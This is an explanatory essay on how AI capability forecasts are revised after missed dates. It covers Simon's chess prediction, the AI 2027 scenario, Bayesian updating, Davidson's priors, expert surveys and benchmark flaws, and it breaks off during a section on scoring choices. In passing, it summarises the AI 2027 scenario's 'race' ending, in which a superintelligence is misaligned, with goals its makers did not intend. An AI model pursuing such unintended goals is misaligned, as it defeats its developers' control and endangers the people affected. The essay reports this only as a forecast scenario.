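# How AI Forecasts Treat Contrary Developments: Delay or a Different Trajectory

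## What a missed AI forecast can mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) predict when machines will reach some ability, such as writing software as well as a professional programmer, and often how they will get there. Researchers have made such forecasts in public since the 1950s. Some abilities have arrived earlier than predicted and others later, and after a miss the forecaster has to decide what it means before making the next prediction. One of the oldest cases concerns chess.

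### The chess forecast of 1958

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He wrote the text with Allen Newell, his partner in some of the earliest AI research. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) contains four predictions for the next ten years: that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition"; that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; that a computer would write music that critics accept as having aesthetic value; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

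Simon and Newell also had a particular approach in mind. They distinguished well-structured problems, which a known and feasible computation can solve, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, which no such computation can solve. People handle ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out a few promising options and ignore the rest, and Simon and Newell believed they had begun to program computers to do the same. Their chess program, written with Cliff Shaw, followed this idea. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, they aimed to imitate how grandmasters play, and the program took more than an hour per move.

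The deadline passed in 1967 without a machine champion. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed the win to brute calculation of 200 million positions a second.

Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, reports that Simon was pleased, because thirty years instead of ten seemed to him a rather small error factor. (The match actually came forty years after the speech, a factor of four.) But he was also disappointed that the success came from brute force rather than heuristic search.

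The forecast event happened thirty years late, and the forecast was arguably wrong about the route too, though Simon disputed that. In their half of the 1997 article, he and Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since its match with Kasparov the year before. The machine had to follow perhaps four or five continuations at each move, so looking one move further ahead takes four or five times the work, and doubling the speed gains only about half a move. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a qualitative change in its play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better valuations of positions, and the ability to notice patterns of pieces. That explains one year's improvement well, but not the level from which the machine started. By their own estimate, a human player almost never examines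 more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move, and they granted that the machine's basic strategy was not meant to imitate a human.

How a computer won at chess mattered because Simon and Newell had made a larger claim, that machines would before long handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds. A win by selecting moves as a grandmaster does would have suggested that machines might soon handle problems like the executive's sick-leave policy. A win by fast search was much weaker evidence of that. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which revisits the lecture sixty-three years on, still places the endpoint Simon described a considerable distance away. In the e-mail exchange of Rapaport and Simon (1998), however, Simon had rated the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would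 make them again, for the same reasons.

### Dates, paths and probabilities

Simon and Newell had mixed two kinds of forecast. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. A trajectory forecast is a claim about which events will happen, in what order, at what rate and with what effects. Their ten-year deadline was a crude timeline forecast, without probabilities, and their account of heuristics was a trajectory forecast.

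A timeline is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers' central estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Even with the milestone fixed, people tend to quote one figure from the distribution, and the choice of figure matters. Suppose a forecaster assigns these chances to some milestone:

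| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 15% | 50% |
| 2030 | 10% | 60% |
| 2031 | 10% | 70% |
| 2032 | 5% | 75% |
| Later (a few per cent a year at most), or never | 25% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the milestone has an even chance of having arrived, is the end of 2029. The 50% probability interval, the range with a quarter of the probability on either side, runs from some time in 2028 to the end of 2032. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2027, the most likely year was wrong, but the forecaster had given that outcome an 80% chance.

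### Four ways to read a deviation

On a delay reading, AI is following the expected path more slowly. The order of events and the mechanism behind them stay the same, and only the dates change. If developments that the forecaster expected in two years took three, those expected in four years should take about six. Simon's remark about the error factor is an example of this reading. The reading is convenient because it keeps most of the forecast, but it calls for caution because a forecaster who changes only the dates keeps every other assumption without examining it.

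Under an alternative-trajectory reading, a missed forecast is evidence that AI development is following a different path from the one predicted. Moving the predicted dates back doesn't correct the forecast, because some of the expected events may never happen or may happen in a different order. The next forecast has to be based on a new account of what drives progress.

It can be hard to tell whether a forecaster now expects a delay or a different trajectory. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, looks back to OpenAI's release of its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Many people in the industry hoped that training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would carry over to messier work such as booking a flight. During 2025 it became apparent that it mostly did not. One senior employee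 at an AI company told Wiblin that this had basically ruled out a plausible path to very rapid gains, which is a finding about the trajectory. In public forecasts, it appeared only as a later date. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, moved over the year from July 2031 to November 2033. Anyone who saw only those dates would have taken the change for a simple delay. Wiblin was not very confident in the trajectory explanation, since AI companies have repeatedly exhausted one way of improving their models and then found another.

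The measurement may also be at fault, rather than the forecast. Sarma and colleagues list two common defects of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score so near the top that further progress no longer shows. Test questions also leak into training data, which makes models look better than they are. A bad measure can therefore make progress look surprisingly slow or surprisingly fast when it is neither. The right response is to leave the forecast's dates and path unchanged until someone has repaired the measure, and to be less sure in the meantime of where things stand. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov raised a similar dispute. Seirawan thought that Kasparov had prepared poorly and had not understood the machine's weaknesses, so the match made the computer look stronger than it was.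 But he also thought the human's defeat inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007", so by his own account these problems affected the date by about a decade.

Finally, people may have slowed AI development on purpose. A company can pause training, or a government can restrict it. Many forecasts apply only if a stated condition holds, and when it fails, events have not tested the forecast. Simon and Newell's proviso about the rules was such a condition. If the chess authorities had banned computers from championship play, the lack of a machine champion would not have been evidence about what machines could do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attaches a similar condition to its date for AI that can replace human AI researchers, which assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A forecaster who explains a miss this way needs two predictions next time,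 one for progress under restraint and one for progress after the restraint ends. Progress after the restraint ends may be fast, because chips and research ideas can accumulate during a pause.

### AI 2027 and its vocabulary

The richest recent case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the next few years in dated instalments. It was published on 3 April 2025, and the first instalment is set in mid-2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

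The story begins with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users, which are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on agents that speed up AI research itself. By early 2026, its research on better training methods runs 50% faster than it would without AI. In February 2027, China steals the company's best model. In March, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. With coding automated, the company trains its systems in the remaining research skills, and AI soon does most of the research. By the end of 2027, there is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

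*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues and the superintelligence is misaligned, with goals its makers did not intend. The "slowdown" ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, accepts only the race ending as realistic.

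In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to work with even if the scenario itself is unlikely. *AI 2027* used its authors' most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers missed this distinction. The authors also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in a straight line, while from 2027 it relies on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. A good match in the early years is therefore evidence for the trend lines, but only weak evidence for the loop.

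Arguments about the scenario rely on a few measures. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The scenario's forecast is partly based on a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that time horizons on coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general capability.

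Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, and the kind of work matters a great deal. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI workforce equals 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at thirty times human speed, yet the company's research on better methods goes only four times as fast because coding is just one of the things that limit the speed of research.

The group's later forecasts use three milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least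 as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AC and SAR definitions depend on a choice that no company is likely to face in that form, so forecasters have to infer from other evidence whether AI has reached either milestone.

### Why the choice of reading matters

Within six months of the publication of *AI 2027*, forecasters had interpreted contrary developments both as a delay and as a sign of a different trajectory. In August 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to 2029, citing better models of the timeline and slightly slower progress than he had expected. *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the scenario's timeline, instead examined where AI companies were directing their effort. OpenAI had shifted strongly towards consumer products, including a video app and shopping features, and Meta and xAI were building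 AI companions. In FutureSearch's assessment, only Anthropic was focusing heavily on coding agents to speed up its own research. FutureSearch considered this "light" evidence that a takeoff driven by automated research would come much later than in the scenario, if companies pursued it at all.

The products a company sells are light evidence because they are a poor guide to what its researchers use internally. In November 2026 the scenario's forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier, largely because of a METR report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts, so outsiders cannot fully check that evidence either.

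These readings lead to different preparations. If *AI 2027* describes the right path at the wrong speed, governments and companies still need the safeguards it implies, such as protection of AI models against theft by a foreign state and ways to check an automated researcher's goals, but they need them later and have more time to develop them well. If companies turn to consumer products and automated research stalls, the effects on people who use those products and workers who compete with them are more pressing than the risk from an unreleased research system. If people suspect a measurement is faulty, they need better tests before anyone relaxes or panics. A deliberate slowdown leaves the original dangers in place and gives people a limited time to deal with them.

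Planners usually have to act before they know which reading is right. Sarma and colleagues advise them to prepare for a range of scenarios and to name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or the automation of more than half of AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and concludes that a plan is bad if it needs the decisive events to come after 2027 or has no fallback in case they do.

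## How far a missed date should move a forecast

The imaginary forecaster from earlier gave her milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027. If the year ends without it, she rules out 2027 but doesn't otherwise change her view of AI development. She divides each remaining chance by 0.80 so that they add up to 100% again. The chance of arrival in 2028 rises from 15% to almost 19%, and the median moves from the end of 2029 to the end of 2030.

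In this case, a missed year moved the median by a year only because of the numbers she started with. Some forecasts should move by half a year for each year of waiting, and others by two years or more. The size of the move depends on how fast the forecaster thought progress was, and even more on how sure she was about that.

### What waiting reveals about the pace

The hazard rate of an event is the probability that it happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a forecaster considers three accounts of AI development, each with its own hazard rate for reaching a milestone. On the fast account, current methods lead straight to the milestone, and the hazard rate is 30% a year. On the slow account, which corresponds to a delay, the same methods work but take longer, and the rate is 10% a year. On the last account, which corresponds to a different trajectory, current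 methods will not get there at all, and the chance that somebody succeeds by another route is only 1% a year. She gives these accounts probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. All of these figures are made up.

When three years pass without the milestone, the forecaster updates her weights using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. She multiplies her earlier probability for each account by the chance of three years without the milestone if that account is true. That chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, for the fast account, 0.729 for the slow one and 0.970 for the last. The products are 0.137, 0.255 and 0.243, which add up to 0.635. She divides each product by that sum to get the new weights of 0.22, 0.40 and 0.38.

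The median comes from the chance that the milestone is still outstanding after t years, which at the start is:

S(t) = 0.40 × 0.7ᵗ + 0.35 × 0.9ᵗ + 0.25 × 0.99ᵗ

Let S(t) be the probability that the event has not happened by year t. If each year's chance is spread evenly over its months, S(t) falls to one half at about year 5.3, which is the forecaster's original median. After three years without the event, S(t) is 0.635, so her new median is the point where S(t) falls to half of that, at about year 12.6.

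| Years without arrival | Fast | Slow | Not by this route | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | year 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | year 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | year 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.38 | year 12.6 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 | year 15.6 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.46 | year 18.8 |

Over three years, the median has moved more than seven years later. A rational forecaster's date can move later by more than a year for each year that passes, because the forecaster learns both that some of the possible years are over and that the account that predicted fast progress, which supplied most of the early dates, was probably wrong.

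As the wait goes on, the slow account (a delay) gains a little probability until the fourth year and then starts to lose it, because a long enough wait is surprising even at 10% a year. The account on which current methods fail (a different trajectory) gains probability throughout. Someone who responds to a missed date only by moving to "the same, but later" must therefore have ruled out this third account beforehand. If this forecaster had done so, and split her probability between fast and slow in the same proportion, the same three years of evidence would have moved her median from year 3.3 to year 7.2, a shift of 3.9 years instead of 7.3.

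If a forecaster is certain that the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year, she always puts the chance that the event won't happen in the next t years at 0.9ᵗ, however long she has already waited. Her median date is always 6.6 years away, so each year without the event moves that date exactly one year later. A forecaster who believed in a constant hazard of about 3.4% a year would be right to say every year that a technology is twenty years off, though people often make fun of such forecasts. The weakness in both forecasts is the certainty about the rate, because even decades without the event wouldn't change the forecaster's estimate of it.

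When a milestone has something like a timetable, a forecaster should move its expected date back by less than the time that has passed without it. If she knows that the milestone will arrive within ten years, with every moment equally likely, her median is year 5 at the start and year 6.5 after three years without it. A construction project with a finished design may fit this pattern. It is hard to see what would justify such an end date for a system that nobody knows how to build.

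In practice, a missed date is rarely the only thing a forecaster learns. Suppose that during the third year AI systems take over a large share of programming, and that she would have given this a 60% chance on the fast account, 30% on the slow one and 10% on the last. If she also multiplies by these figures, the weights become about 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, and the median moves back from year 12.6 to about year 7.2. This single observation undoes most of the effect of the wait, but she can use it only if she has some idea of what to expect under each account before the milestone arrives.

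### Sixty-four years without AGI

The priors in this example were arbitrary, and they matter a great deal. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) looked for a more disciplined way to choose them. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research is usually thought to have begun, and who has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by 2036.

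One answer is the mathematician Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days should put the chance of another sunrise at (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. If each of the 64 years up to 2020 counts as a failure to develop AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

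Davidson thinks this is far too high because the rule starts out too optimistic. It gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. Even after the 64 failures, the forecast still reflects much of that initial optimism. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

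His own rule lets the forecaster choose two numbers. One is the first-trial probability, 1/N, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. The other is a number of "virtual successes", v, which determines how firmly she holds to that starting point. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/v)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, 64 years without AGI, each counted as a failed trial, lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, a factor of 33. Six decades without AGI should therefore move a forecast that expected it at once much further than one that expected it to take centuries.

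Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. He argues that a person could put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they had thought, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Under this rule, with one virtual success, the median wait is N − 1 years at the start and N + n − 1 years after n failures. Each failed year makes the remaining wait a year longer, and that wait also starts a year later, so the median date moves exactly two years later with each failed year. In the example with three accounts, it moved a little over two years later in the first year and 3.2 years later in the fifth. Both forecasters are unsure of the hazard rate and learn about it by waiting.

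Davidson bases the value of 1/300 on comparisons with other technologies. For instance, he lists eleven ambitious goals of serious scientific fields, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considers all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts any value from 1/1000 to 1/100.

He also varies what counts as a trial. If each trial is a calendar year, his central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%. It rises to 8% if trials track the work of researchers, and to 15% if they track the computing power used to develop AI. These inputs were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contain many more trials than earlier sixteen-year periods did. On this view, a year without AGI should count in proportion to the effort that went into it, so a year in which the leading companies stopped training would hardly count as a failure.

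Wiblin argues that the AI industry can grow until about 2032 by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from the rest of the economy, but that little will be left to draw on after that. If so, the yearly chance of a breakthrough is unusually high before 2032 and falls afterwards. Reaching 2033 without AGI should then push the forecast date back by more than the number of years missed.

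Davidson's overall estimate of 8% by 2036 combines these rules. He gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never be built. He then reduced each rule's weight according to the probability it had given to AGI being built by now, the same calculation as with the three accounts of AI progress. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own.

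The method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term predictions too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The omission would make them too low once systems came close. His 8% is a starting estimate that doesn't consider what AI can do, and a forecaster who has watched AI systems improve since 2021 should have revised it by now.

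### Why revisions should be hard to predict

A forecaster who expects to lower her probability next month has a reason to lower it today. If she is using everything she knows, her current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold next month, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

This is consistent with the earlier example, even though the median there moved later every year. The probability of arrival by the end of year 5 starts at 48.8%. There is a 15.75% chance that the milestone arrives in the first year, which would raise that probability to 100%. Otherwise it falls to 39.3%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 48.8%, so the likely small revision downwards balances the unlikely large one upwards.

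However, the large revision has not happened for anyone who is still making the forecast. Until a milestone is reached, a rational forecaster can keep moving her date later, and an observer could have guessed the direction each time. Steady postponement alone therefore doesn't prove bias.

Economic forecasts are easier to check, because the series does not stop early when something happens. Forecasters predict growth in a given year again and again as that year approaches. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used such forecasts of a fixed event to test whether each revision was correlated with earlier ones. In the simplest version, one fits the equation

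revision now = a + b × previous revision + error

and b should be zero. A positive b means that a forecaster who has just cut her estimate will probably cut it again, which suggests that she absorbs news too gradually. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation.

Tests of this kind need many revisions. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. When there are only a few forecasts of each event, *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposes pooling the revisions across several events to make the test more powerful.

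Another test measures how much people change their minds in total. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that a rational person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, also become more certain. For a probability p, the paper measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

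The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since the average of q is p, the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both come up heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is ¼ × ¾, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

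Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 50% to 70%, then to 40%, then to 60%. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.17, while her uncertainty, p(1 − p), has fallen by only 0.01. This is very weak evidence that she overreacts to news. Under the bound Augenblick and Rabin proved, an observer can reject rationality with 95% confidence only if a single series starting at 50% shows movement above 2.69. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so she would need 68 of them. Their simulations suggest that the true threshold is nearer 1.31, which would still take 33 swings.

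A series of dates is even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of a person's expected values for some quantity, however wild, can by itself show that she is irrational, because any such sequence would be likely in some situation. An observer also needs to know how uncertain she was at each point. Most published AI forecasts give a single median date, sometimes with a rough range, and a median alone doesn't show that uncertainty either.

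With enough data, researchers can measure faults in how people revise their forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Augenblick and Rabin expect excess movement from people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before. The economists Nordhaus studied appear to have revised too little. Neither result gives much reason to assume in advance that AI forecasters revise too much or too little.

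### How published dates have moved

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times. The survey asks them when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar, since it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The dates in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article about the new results.

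| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

thezvi quotes a slightly different figure of 2060 for the 2022 survey, from the paper on the 2023 one. Either way the date hardly moved in six years and then came forward by twelve or thirteen in little more than one.

Waiting alone cannot produce this pattern. In all the examples above, a year without the milestone either moved the median later or left the wait unchanged. These researchers moved the date earlier three times in a row, so unless the sample or the questions changed, they were reacting to new AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 survey, which ended in August, and the next one, in October 2023.

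Changes in wording do not explain the largest shift. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that other researchers reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, in a 2019 follow-up, so much of that survey does not fit into the series.

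The definition affects the dates, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey showed. For the full automation of all occupations, the answers were 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between the two definitions was still 56 years in the latest survey, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran it could not fully explain the difference. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The direction in which the dates move deserves more trust than any single year.

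Some of the drop from 2060 to 2047 could come from asking different people. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at two machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew on six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, almost four times as many as the year before. Comparing only respondents from the original two conferences would help separate the effect of the new sample from a change in opinion. The later move from 2047 to 2042 is less affected by this problem because the 2024 survey also used six venues, but it is small enough that a different mix of respondents might account for it.

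Only about a tenth of those invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues the survey recruits from. If people who see the strongest systems first have been dropping out of the sample, the published dates may have moved less than expert opinion as a whole.

No later survey continues the series. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the middle respondent expected it around 2030. This doesn't show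 a further drop from 2042, because the sample was tiny and the definition of AGI was much easier to meet.

Metaculus dates are available more often, though they too depend on who takes part. In the eleven months from August 2025 to July 2026, the community's date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone, became sixteen months later, moving from April 2027 to August 2028. As the example with three accounts showed, this can happen when people are unsure of the pace and nothing arrives, but it would also happen if they had learned something discouraging.

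During 2025, the forecast date on the platform's more demanding question moved from July 2031 to November 2033, more than twice as fast as the calendar. By July 2026 it had come back to October 2032, a net delay of fifteen months in the roughly eighteen months since the start of 2025. The change up to January 2026 looked like rapidly growing pessimism, but the change over the whole period was close to what a constant hazard rate would produce.

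Resolution criteria, the conditions that decide when a question counts as answered, probably affect how early or late these dates are more than how much they move. Sarma and colleagues mention that some of Metaculus's criteria for AGI involve robotics, so AI could take over most office work without resolving the question. Criteria that stay the same cannot move a date by themselves. But a group's date may move even if none of its members has revised a forecast, because people join and leave.

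In 2025, all forecasters also had a new reason to expect slower progress. Wiblin reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Going from almost no thinking time to a minute per question was feasible, but there were not enough chips in the world to repeat the increase on the same scale.

Tracking named individuals avoids the problem of a crowd whose membership changes. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts thirteen people who published at least two dated forecasts between 2023 and April 2026. They include Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and well-known sceptics of short timelines such as Ege Erdil. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, most of those who revised moved their dates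 later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved earlier again. The AI Futures forecasters followed the same pattern, then moved their dates sharply earlier again in November 2026.

The forecasts come from the same people but cover different milestones. Some are for a superhuman coder and others for the automation of nearly all remote work, and some people changed their definition from one forecast to the next. A one-year shift in a person's date may therefore reflect a different question. FutureSearch also had to group the forecasts into four rough dates and estimate many of the ranges.

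Forecasts that moved earlier, then later, then earlier again are weak evidence of overreaction. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three revisions would alternate a quarter of the time. They would all go in the same direction, as in the AI Impacts surveys, another quarter of the time. The thirteen forecasters also aren't thirteen independent tests, because they follow the same model releases and read each other's forecasts. Their agreement in any one period may only show that they responded to the same news, as rational forecasters would.

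A proper test would be possible if forecasters gave a probability for a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2030, and restated it every quarter under the same definition. These probabilities would have a known scale, and the forecasts would eventually resolve. With enough people and questions, researchers could pool the revisions and find out whether AI forecasters react to news too slowly or overreact to it. The current records have only three or four median dates per person, so researchers can establish which way opinion moved and roughly when, but must then look at the reasons people gave.

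## Checking whether the measurement is at fault

Forecasters usually justify a new date by citing an observation, such as a benchmark score lower than they predicted or a model that finished longer tasks than they thought possible. They need to know that the surprise isn't a measurement error before they ask whether it means a delay or a different trajectory.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has slowed, and then scores on a benchmark she follows stop rising. If progress has slowed, the chance of such a stall is, say, 90%. If it hasn't, a sound benchmark might still stall 5% of the time, so by Bayes' rule she should raise her estimate from 20% to 82%. But on an old benchmark where the best models already score close to full marks, the chance of a stall without a slowdown might be 40%, and she should raise her estimate only to 36%.

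Surprisingly fast progress needs the same scrutiny as surprisingly slow progress, because someone who checks the measurement only when she dislikes the result will miss the errors that favour her view.

### Broken items and exhausted tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. *AI 2027* made one of its early predictions about scores on this benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

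That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If no correct solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a forecaster who had predicted 90% would be wrong because of the faulty problems rather than AI's abilities. OpenAI chose to audit problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Because the errors run in both directions, adding a few points to an old score wouldn't correct it.

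A sound test can also be too easy. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires some tasks that the model fails. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It was therefore unclear whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

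The problem grew with later models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from other scores that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview should have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, but METR's longest task took 30 hours. METR can add harder tasks, but a skilled person needs a full working week to establish that a task takes 40 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

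A percentage score stops showing progress once it saturates. A time horizon has no upper limit, but once it depends on extending a curve beyond the longest task, a few lucky successes can raise it sharply.

### Scoring choices

Even with good tasks, the result depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had recorded at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, so a forecaster who followed only that figure would have seen almost no change.

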